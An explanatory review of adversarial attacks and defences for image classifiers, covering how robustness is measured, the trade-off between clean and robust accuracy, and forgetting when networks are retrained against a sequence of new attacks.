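# Ensembles and continual learning in adversarial defence, and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

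## Attacks on image classifiers and how defences are scored

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck or stop sign. A classifier that is very accurate on ordinary photographs can still misclassify one that somebody has deliberately altered by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the method that produces it an attack. Most defences protect against the attack their designers had in mind, but people keep inventing new attacks.

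Ensemble learning combines several models into one system, and continual learning updates a model as new tasks arrive. Some recent defences use both of these older ideas and are meant to add protection against each new attack without losing the earlier protection or the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### What an attacker may change

Write x for an image, y for its correct class and f for the classifier, whose weights are θ. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct answer. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, define an attack as a maximisation:

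x′ = the image in C(x) for which L(f(x′), y) is largest

Here C(x) is the set of images the attacker may put in place of x. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace the cat image with an image of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer.

Most research sets the limit with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Four are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ limit caps the largest change to any single value. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness.
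- The ℓ2 limit caps the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
- The ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.
- The ℓ0 limit caps how many pixels change, however much each one changes.

None of these sets of allowed changes contains the others. CIFAR-10, the field's usual test bed, has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel pictures, each with 3,072 colour values. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses typical limits for this dataset of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Moving every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 attacker can instead change a single value by 127 steps of 1/255, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A model hardened against one of these attackers may therefore be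 vulnerable to the other.

Other attacks are not constrained by the norms. StAdv, a spatial attack, shifts each pixel by a small distance. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel changes some pixel values greatly, although the difference is hardly visible. ReColor maps the colours of an image to slightly different ones, and further attacks imitate fog, snow or JPEG compression artefacts. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that the space of possible changes is too large, and too hard to model mathematically, for a defender to anticipate all of it.

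### Finding the change, and training against it

Nobody can compute the exact worst image for a large network, so attack procedures search for a bad one. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each colour value must move to raise the loss, and moves every value by the full allowance ε in that direction:

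x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step α. Whenever a step leaves the permitted set, PGD projects the image back to the nearest permitted one (written Π) and carries on from there:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the two as a weaker and a stronger way of solving the same maximisation.

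AutoAttack is a standard battery of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth, Square, only queries the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The battery needs no manual tuning, which matters because a badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 and ran it on more than 50 defended models. They measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

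The main defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Wang and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, where δ is the change and S is the set of permitted changes. The outer minimum is ordinary training. The defender takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current weights, adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly, and repeats with the next batch. With ten PGD steps, a common number, each weight update requires about ten additional passes through the network. The defender must choose S before training, and the resulting network is protected mostly against changes in that set.

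### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs. When a defender adds protection around an existing classifier, called the target model, a gray-box attacker knows the target model but not the added defence. Gray-box results can overstate the defence's robustness because the attacker prepares images against the target model alone, without searching for weaknesses in the defence.

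An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Such attacks are necessary because a defence can spoil the gradients that standard attacks follow and still leave adversarial examples that fool the classifier, a failure known as gradient masking. Diffusion-based purification, for example, passes each image through an image-generating model meant to remove the attacker's change before classification. It looked strong in early tests. Talluri cites work from 2025 in which Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled the method's randomness properly. The robustness then collapsed, even for a version that took a majority vote over several runs.

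### Clean, robust, average and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them. There are two ways to combine results from several attacks, and they can give very different impressions of a system's robustness.

In a simple example, a system classifies ten unmodified images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 3, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6. Robust accuracy is 70% under A and 60% under B, so average accuracy is 65%. Union accuracy counts only the images that the system classifies correctly under every attack in the set. Only images 7 to 10 meet that condition, so union accuracy is 40%.

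*S2O* (2026), a paper on a method of adversarial training, notes that union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single score. How far below that score it falls depends on how many images both attacks fool. If A and B had fooled entirely different images, the union accuracy would have been 30%. If B had fooled every image that A fooled, it would have been 60%. The single scores are the same in all of these cases, so they don't determine the union accuracy.

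The gap is often far larger with real models. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ2 attacks only, then tested it against four attacks. Its accuracy was 91.17% on clean images, 69.7% under ℓ2, 44.94% under ReColor, 28.41% under ℓ∞ and 2.08% under StAdv. The average across the four attacks is 36.28%, which overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose StAdv. The union accuracy is 1.24%.

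Averages also depend on the evaluator's choice of weights. Wang and colleagues train and test against 21 attacks, and on CIFAR-10 they give each of the three norm attacks six times the weight of each of the other 18. That is a defensible guess about what attackers do, but different weights would give the same model a different score. Union accuracy uses no weights, but it depends heavily on which attacks are in the set, so union figures over different sets are not comparable.

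### The worst case over many attacks

To compare defences in the 2023 benchmark MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack (the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, StAdv, ReColor and four others) at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. For each attack, they trained a modest network against that attack alone and divided the defence's accuracy by that network's accuracy. They used this ratio instead of raw accuracy because some attacks are harder to resist than others. A score of 100 means that the defence does as well as the network trained against that attack.

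Averaged over all attacks, the best defence scored 67.76. On its worst attack, the best defence scored 3.30. That second number is a ratio, though later papers sometimes quote it as an accuracy. Since no specialist can be more than 100% accurate, it does imply an accuracy of at most 3.3% on the attack in question. Random guessing among ten classes gets 10%, and every one of the 16 models did worse than that in its worst case. (A model can do worse than guessing because the attacker steers it towards a wrong class, whereas a guesser who ignores the picture gives the attacker nothing to steer.)

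The test was demanding. None of the models had trained on all the attacks in it, and the strengths went well past the usual limits, up to five times the customary 0.5 for ℓ2. Strength probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, however. In 2025, Dai and colleagues took models trained against a single attack and tested them on twelve attacks, each at one fixed strength. The best union accuracy was 8.36%, again below chance. Training on the attacks used in the test made a large difference. On the four-attack test where the ℓ2-trained model had a union accuracy of 1.24%, a model trained on all four reached 37.44%, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.3%.

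The MultiRobustBench leaderboard has grown since 2023, but it still uses the same nine attacks at 20 strengths. Wang and colleagues quote an entry that was not among the original 16, a model fine-tuned with a method called E-AT. Its average score of 52.17 is well below the old record. It is unclear whether any newer entry has raised the worst-case score. In April 2026, Talluri still ranked worst-case robustness to many attacks first among the field's open gaps, but cited the 2023 result as the evidence.

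Progress is easier to find on narrower sets of attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100. Both datasets have a hundred classes, so these results are far above the 1% that guessing would give, but they don't cover spatial or colour changes.

### Combining models and updating them

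Ensemble learning relies on different models making different mistakes. If three models each misclassify a tenth of the images, but no two misclassify the same image, a majority vote corrects all the errors. The benefit shrinks as the errors overlap, and an attacker has good reason to look for a change that fools all the models at once.

There are two ways to combine models. One is to average their outputs. Each model assigns a probability to each class, and the system takes the mean, with the same weights for every image. The other is to add a gate, a component that uses the image to set each model's weight. Researchers usually call the gate a router when it picks among specialised models, called experts. *Robust CurveMoE* uses a gate.

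Suppose a system has one expert for attack A and one for attack B, and it receives an image altered by attack A. The first expert gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. The second, which is meant for a different attack, gives a wrong class 0.95. In a plain average, the wrong class gets at least 0.475 and the correct one at most 0.425, so the system misclassifies the image even though the first expert was right. A gate that gives the first expert a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2 raises the correct class to at least 0.64. If the gate mistakenly reverses the weights, the result is worse than the plain average.

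Continual learning concerns models that must learn things one after another. In adversarial defence, the defender meets a series of attacks, called an attack sequence, and each step is a stage. A 2024 position paper by Dai and colleagues sets out requirements for this setting. At any time the system must keep its error low on all the attacks known so far, measured by the worst of them for each image. When a new attack appears, a higher error is tolerable for a limited grace period, after which the stricter limit applies again. Their defender learns how each new attack works, but they also describe a harder situation in which it must adapt using only the attacked images that have turned up.

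Further training an existing model on a new attack tends to damage what it learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and robust training usually lowers clean accuracy as well. Combining continual learning with an ensemble is meant to avoid both problems. The defender can add or adjust a component for the new attack without changing those for earlier attacks, so there is less to overwrite, and can keep the original classifier for unaltered images. Performance then depends heavily on the gate or the averaging rule, because an expert's robustness does not help with an image that the router sends to another component.

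## Why robustness costs accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images, and larger training attacks lower it more. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their undefended network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%, while networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reached 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from zero to 41.93%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reported almost the same clean accuracies at those three attack sizes (89.02%, 85.71% and 79.81%) with a different network and a faster training method.

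Adding clean images back into training does not remove the trade-off. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each batch clean, the 8/255 network gained about five points of clean accuracy and lost about four of robust accuracy. High clean accuracy after adversarial training can also be a sign that the defence has failed. In the 2025 experiments, plain FGSM training at 8/255 gave the best clean accuracy of four methods, 84.89%, but a robust accuracy of 0.00%, because the network had learned to resist only the weak single-step attack.

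Researchers disagree about why making networks robust lowers their accuracy on clean images. The loss may be temporary if it comes from current training methods, but no amount of data or better training will remove it if it comes from the images themselves.

### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off exists in an artificial problem with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each "image" is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features. The argument has four premises:

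1. One feature is reliable but imperfect. It equals the correct class with probability p, and the opposite class otherwise.
2. Each of the other d features is nearly worthless alone. It varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and its average leans towards the correct class by a small amount η.
3. Together, the weak features almost settle the class, because averaging cancels their noise.
4. The attacker may change every feature by 2η, which reverses the lean of the weak features but cannot change the sign of the reliable one.

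Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature points to the correct class 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class shifts the average so that it typically lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is then right about 0.1% of the time.

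A classifier that looks only at the reliable feature is safe from this attacker, but its accuracy stops at p. To do better on clean images it has to follow the weak features when they contradict the reliable one, and this exposes it to the attack. The theorem states how much it must give up:

if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most pδ / (1 − p)

The proof is short. Let A be the classifier's error rate on images where all the evidence points to the correct class, and B its error rate where the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features are right. Then

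clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

Now the attacker reverses the weak features. An image whose reliable feature was right becomes indistinguishable from an image of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier gets it right only by making the kind of mistake that B counts. An image whose reliable feature was wrong now looks like a perfectly normal member of the other class, and the classifier gets it right only with probability A. So

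robust accuracy = pB + (1 − p)A

When p is at least one half, this is never more than p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean images can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. At 95% there is no trade-off, since a classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate both on clean images and under attack. More data would not help, because even a classifier built with complete knowledge of the data distribution must use the weak features to get above 95%.

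Tsipras and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in real images by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the answer, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the attack size. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Ilyas and colleagues with a similar explanation for larger networks, which learn features that are useful on clean images but fragile under small changes. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but they don't establish the theorem's assumption that real images lack sturdier features that would work equally well.

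### Clean errors and boundary errors

A robust classifier has to get an image right and also keep it right when the attacker moves it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate these two requirements:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary (the dividing line between its classes) for an attacker to push them across. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The 8/255 network of Tsipras and colleagues had a clean error of 20.43% and a boundary error of 37.64%, so most of its errors under attack were on images it classified correctly without an attack.

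Zhang and colleagues turn the decomposition into a training method called TRADES. For each image, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · [ the maximum over x′ in C(x) of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean image and for its worst altered version, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight β (1/λ in the original) sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, with a small network and a 20-step attack at about 8/255, raising it had this effect:

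| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds six points and loses about five. On MNIST, the same range of weights reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, perhaps because the task is so easy.

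A gain in clean accuracy doesn't always come with an equal loss in robust accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a network on a random mix of clean images and attacks of several sizes. Giving clean images more weight improved a small network's accuracy both on clean CIFAR-10 images (from 92.08% to 92.77%) and under the 8/255 attack (from 43.45% to 44.85%). A larger network gained 0.37 percentage points on clean images but lost 1.64 under that attack. Evidently, a small network can fall short of the best trade-off available to it, in which case a better training method improves both scores.

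The decomposition allows both errors to be zero, so it does not make a trade-off inevitable. But Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict. They divide a line into strips as wide as the attacker's reach, with the two classes alternating. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no clean errors but fails on every point under attack. One that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The conflict arises because the classes are so close together.

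### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real image classes do not lie close together. For four datasets, they measured how far each training image is from the nearest training image of a different class. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 differs by 0.212 in ℓ∞ distance. The usual attack moves an image by 8/255, or about 0.031, so the two images would not meet even if both were moved towards each other. The classes in MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet were also more than twice the attack size apart, as were those in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after a few duplicate or very noisy images were removed.

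They then prove that separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that images of different classes always differ by at least 2r, and that the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attacker who moves a cat image by less than r leaves it less than r from the cats and more than r from everything else, so the classifier is right on every image, clean or attacked. On this view, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerns an unrealistic problem, because its classes overlap and its attacker is very strong compared with the distance between the class averages.

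The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The proof requires separation among all possible images, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could only measure the images in the datasets. In many dimensions, a finite sample can look widely separated even when the underlying classes overlap. This happens in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. With 10,000 weak features, two random items almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, about 67 times the attacker's allowance of 0.06. The two classes would therefore look far apart in a sample of 50,000 items, but the theorem rules out a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. A nearest-member classifier would succeed on those items only if its builder already knew their labels.

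Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and for which a learner can easily reach 100% clean accuracy from examples. It argues that these two facts do not imply that the robust classifier can be learned, and calls this result the "No Free Robustness" theorem.

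A simpler argument that no trade-off is necessary is that people recognise objects accurately and aren't fooled by changes of 8/255, so an accurate and robust classifier already exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robust recognition is possible, but not that it can match the highest clean accuracy.

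### Too little data, or the wrong training

If the conflict is not in the images, something else must explain why defended networks do worse. Yang and colleagues found that theirs failed mostly on new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was clearly large enough to be accurate and robust at once on 50,000 images, but what it had learned carried over badly. (This does not prove that a general rule was there to learn, since large networks can also memorise images with random labels.)

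Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. On CIFAR-10, it gained about one point on clean images and two under attack, which left clean accuracy more than seven points below the undefended network's.

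Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images even when every attacked image has the correct label and a perfect classifier exists. They use linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose there are three inputs, and the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example involves only the third input. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest set, so it gives the first two inputs weights of 0.

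We now add a second correct example, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and answer 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 for each of the first two inputs. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. Predictions get worse on average if the second input has more than three times the variance of the first in the test data. Attacked images can do the same to a network. They are correct examples, but there are too few of them to determine the whole function, and the network gets the rest wrong. The harm disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight.

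This account implies a remedy, robust self-training. The defender trains an ordinary accurate model, uses it to label a large number of unlabelled images, and then trains the robust model on those images too. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. The unlabelled images seem to matter a great deal, because when Yang and colleagues ran a version with only labelled images, its clean accuracy stayed at or below about 85%.

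Experiments on datasets of ordinary size do not all agree on whether more training data narrows the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 narrows as the training set grows, and take this as a hint that it would vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but began to hurt it as they added more.

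### What published defences give up

Papers on robust models rarely report how well an undefended model would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an undefended reference from that of each defended model. One reference is the best published undefended model on the same dataset. Another is an undefended model with the same architecture, or a similar one if no exact match was published. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points for the 90 models with an exact architecture match.

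| Dataset and attack | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Below best undefended model | Below same architecture | Ten most robust, below best undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 4.04 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.92 | 5.85 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 13.96 | 21.21 |

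The same-architecture column is the better estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust. The best undefended models are often newer designs, and some were trained on huge external image datasets, so the larger gaps partly reflect differences unrelated to defence. Including the approximate matches raises the CIFAR-100 figure from 13.96 to 17.47 points, but at least part of that increase looks like a mistake. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its matched baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. The benchmark uses that same figure for the matched architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset.

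The gap in clean accuracy between defended and undefended models has narrowed over the years, though not steadily. On ImageNet, the average defended model was 25 points below the best undefended model of its time in 2019 and under 14 points below in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 6.4 points in 2018, grew to 14.9 in 2020 as undefended models improved, shrank to 6.3 in 2023, and widened to 8.1 in 2024. These averages depend on which models people submitted each year, and the comparison includes no models from 2025 or 2026.

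CIFAR-100 fares worst on every measure in the table. Bunzel attributes this to the harder task but does not explain the mechanism. Two differences from CIFAR-10 probably contribute. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so each class has 500 images instead of 5,000. Many of its classes also resemble each other, such as maple, oak and willow trees, so a model that has to ignore fine detail loses more of what it needs to tell them apart.

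Part of the difference is that errors are more common on CIFAR-100 to begin with. One training method from 2023 appears on both leaderboards with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10. Its clean accuracy is 8.2 points below Bunzel's baseline on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 points below on CIFAR-10. But errors grow proportionally more on CIFAR-10, by a factor of 1.9 over the undefended network, compared with 1.4 on CIFAR-100.

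### What more data has changed

The leaderboard also allows a rough test of the two explanations, because several groups have trained the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on different amounts of data. The scores below come from Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the leaderboard's tables stored in February 2026. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255.

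| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training set (2020) | 85.29% / 57.14% | 60.86% / 30.03% |
| With extra images (2020) | 91.10% / 65.87% | 69.15% / 36.88% |
| With images from a diffusion model (2023) | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.66% |

Both scores rise on both datasets, by 8 and 14 points on CIFAR-10 and by 14 and 13 on CIFAR-100. If robustness and clean accuracy were already in direct conflict at these levels, a gain in one should have lowered the other. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so data may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the comparison supports the view of Yang, Raghunathan and their colleagues that much of the accuracy loss measured around 2018 came from limited data and poor training rather than a fixed property of the images.

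The best single models have not moved far beyond these. On CIFAR-10, the leader is a larger network from 2024 with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The diffusion-trained network in the table leads on CIFAR-100, and the top ImageNet model scores 78.62% and 59.68% at the smaller attack size of 4/255. Systems that mix a robust classifier with an ordinary one have higher clean accuracy but slightly lower robustness. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported record robust accuracies of 75.28%, 44.78% and 62.12% on the three datasets, and Bunzel repeats them. The leaderboard now lists those models at 73.10%, 42.25% and 58.92%, below the leaders. RobustBench aims to show the best known robust accuracy and accepts results from adaptive attacks, so a stronger attack probably lowered the figures.

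None of this refutes the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. With p = 0.95, the theorem restricts only classifiers that make fewer than 5% clean errors, and the leading defended model on CIFAR-10 makes 6.32%. Nobody knows the corresponding value of p for real photographs, or whether it is below 1. Defended models could still reach a limit on clean accuracy as they approach the 99.5% that the best undefended models achieve on CIFAR-10.

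The remaining gap in clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the undefended baselines were mostly trained without the extra images that the best defended models had. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same enlarged dataset and check whether the gap keeps shrinking as the dataset grows. Robustness has more room to improve than clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leader still has a boundary error of about 20% against the one type of attack it trained for, and that figure excludes the further losses that can come from retraining on a sequence of new attacks.

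## How a model forgets earlier defences when it learns new ones

A defender can fine-tune a robust network on a new attack by continuing its training on images altered by that attack. Each training step updates the same set of weights and can change weights that an earlier defence depended on. The training loss measures errors only on the new attack, so it does not reflect any resulting drop in robustness to earlier ones.

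### New classes and new attacks

Continual learning often means learning new classes. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) study this kind of learning for networks under attack. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks, so the network learns two classes at a time, while the attack stays the same. Their basic network stored 200 old images and trained on them again during each new task. By the end, it classified 48.80% of clean images correctly, but only 0.27% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 17.86% but lowered clean accuracy to 28.18%.

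Part of their explanation applies only when the network is learning new classes. With the standard training loss, an update pushes down the score of a wrong class in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. Say the network learned trucks earlier and is now learning cats. It might give a clean cat image a truck probability of 0.05, and an attack might raise that to 0.40. The update then pushes the truck score down eight times as hard, and the network gets worse at recognising trucks.

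When a model trains on a sequence of new attacks, every stage contains the same classes, such as cats and trucks, and only the alterations to the images are new. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, compare this to continual learning in which the classes stay fixed while the appearance of the inputs changes.

Papers use "new attack" in two senses, a distinction Dai and colleagues highlighted in 2025. In the first, only the search procedure is new, as when PGD replaces FGSM under the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Forgetting is then avoidable in principle, because a network that resists every permitted change also resists those found by a new procedure. In the second, the set of permitted changes is new, as when a spatial attack follows an ℓ2 attack, and robustness to the old set does not guarantee robustness to the new one.

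### Continual adaptive robustness

The goal that Dai and colleagues set for defenders in their 2024 position paper has a formal version, called continual adaptive robustness. Let L(t) be the model's average loss at time t, taking for each test image the known attack that does the most damage. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, L(t) is one minus the union accuracy over the known attacks. The defender succeeds if, at every time t,

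- L(t) ≤ δ_unknown when the defender discovered any of the attacks less than Δt ago
- L(t) ≤ δ_known otherwise

The tolerance δ_known is the smaller of the two, and Δt is the grace period.

Two simple strategies show why all three numbers are needed. A defender could retrain from scratch on every known attack whenever a new one appears, but this takes a long time and so needs a long grace period. The defender could instead train once, as broadly as possible, and never update. This takes no time when a new attack appears, but the error on known attacks stays high.

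The definition sets no condition on clean accuracy. It also allows a defender to forget some earlier protection during the grace period, because the looser limit then covers old attacks as well as the new one. If new attacks arrive more often than once per grace period, the strict limit never applies. The position paper also defines a more demanding goal, adversarial resilience, which limits clean error and requires the error on old attacks to stay within the strict limit even when a new attack has just appeared.

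Both goals assume that the defender finds out about new attacks. That is easy when researchers publish the attack, but otherwise somebody has to notice that the system is failing.

### How much a network forgets

The clearest measurements come from 2025 experiments by Dai and colleagues. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), then fine-tuned it on StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in turn, for ten epochs each, using only the newest attack at each stage. The table shows the network's accuracy after each stage, in per cent.

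| Latest training attack | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| ReColor | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Training on StAdv lowered accuracy against ℓ2 attacks by 24 points. Training on ℓ∞ then restored all of the lost accuracy, although the network saw no ℓ2 attacks at that stage. Forgetting therefore depends on which attack comes next, and it isn't always permanent. Accuracy against StAdv fell much further, from 54.50% to 11.17% and then to 3.93%, close to its level before the network trained on StAdv.

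At the end, clean accuracy was 90.41%, less than one percentage point below its starting value, but union accuracy was 2.49%. A defender who tested the model only on clean images and the newest attack would have found nothing wrong.

Zhou and Hua ran shorter sequences in which only the search procedure changes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM and PGD, both at 8/255, in either order, and also treated "no attack" as a task. PGD accuracy was 45.52% after training on clean images and then PGD, but 17.14% after training on PGD and then FGSM. They conclude that forgetting is worse when an easy attack follows a hard one. The order mattered even more on MNIST, where accuracy was 2.56% on PGD after later FGSM training, but 96.48% on FGSM after later PGD training.

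Zhou and Hua suggest that networks overfit to easy attacks. The network that fell to 17.14% under PGD scored 60.24% under FGSM. This gap seems to reflect the known tendency of FGSM training to protect against little else. Some of the loss would then come from FGSM training itself and occur even if the network had no earlier defence to forget.

The clean-image task gives a more convincing case. When clean training followed PGD training, PGD accuracy dropped to 15.19%, compared with 44.86% for a network trained on both together, a loss of nearly 30 points due purely to the order. A network trained on clean images and then on PGD had a clean accuracy of 71.09%, well below the 83.59% it reached when clean training came last. Zhou and Hua treat this as forgetting too, and argue that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy closely resembles the conflict between old and new tasks. But the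 network trained on both together had a clean accuracy of only 72.58%, so forgetting explains at most a point or two of that loss, and the rest is the usual drop in clean accuracy that comes with robustness.

Even a change of attack strength can cause forgetting. After training on a strong PGD attack and then a weak one, a CIFAR-10 network was 10.89% accurate under the strong attack, compared with 36.57% for joint training. (The paper gives the strong attack a size of 8/255 and the weak one 80/255, which must be a misprint.) On CIFAR-100, however, training on PGD and then FGSM caused almost no forgetting. Accuracy was 20.89%, compared with 21.45% for joint training.

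### Why training against one attack can undo another

Wang and colleagues, whose work on 21 attacks treats the choice of training attack as a gambling problem, measured how training on one attack affects robustness to others. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that was robust to ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuned it on single attacks for three epochs at a time, and recorded how accuracy changed under each of the others. Over all pairs of attacks, the changes added up to −0.355, so the losses outweighed the gains. Training on norm attacks improved robustness to most other attacks, such as snow and JPEG artefacts, but training on most of those other attacks reduced robustness to norm attacks. Training on the Pixel attack even lowered accuracy under Pixel itself.

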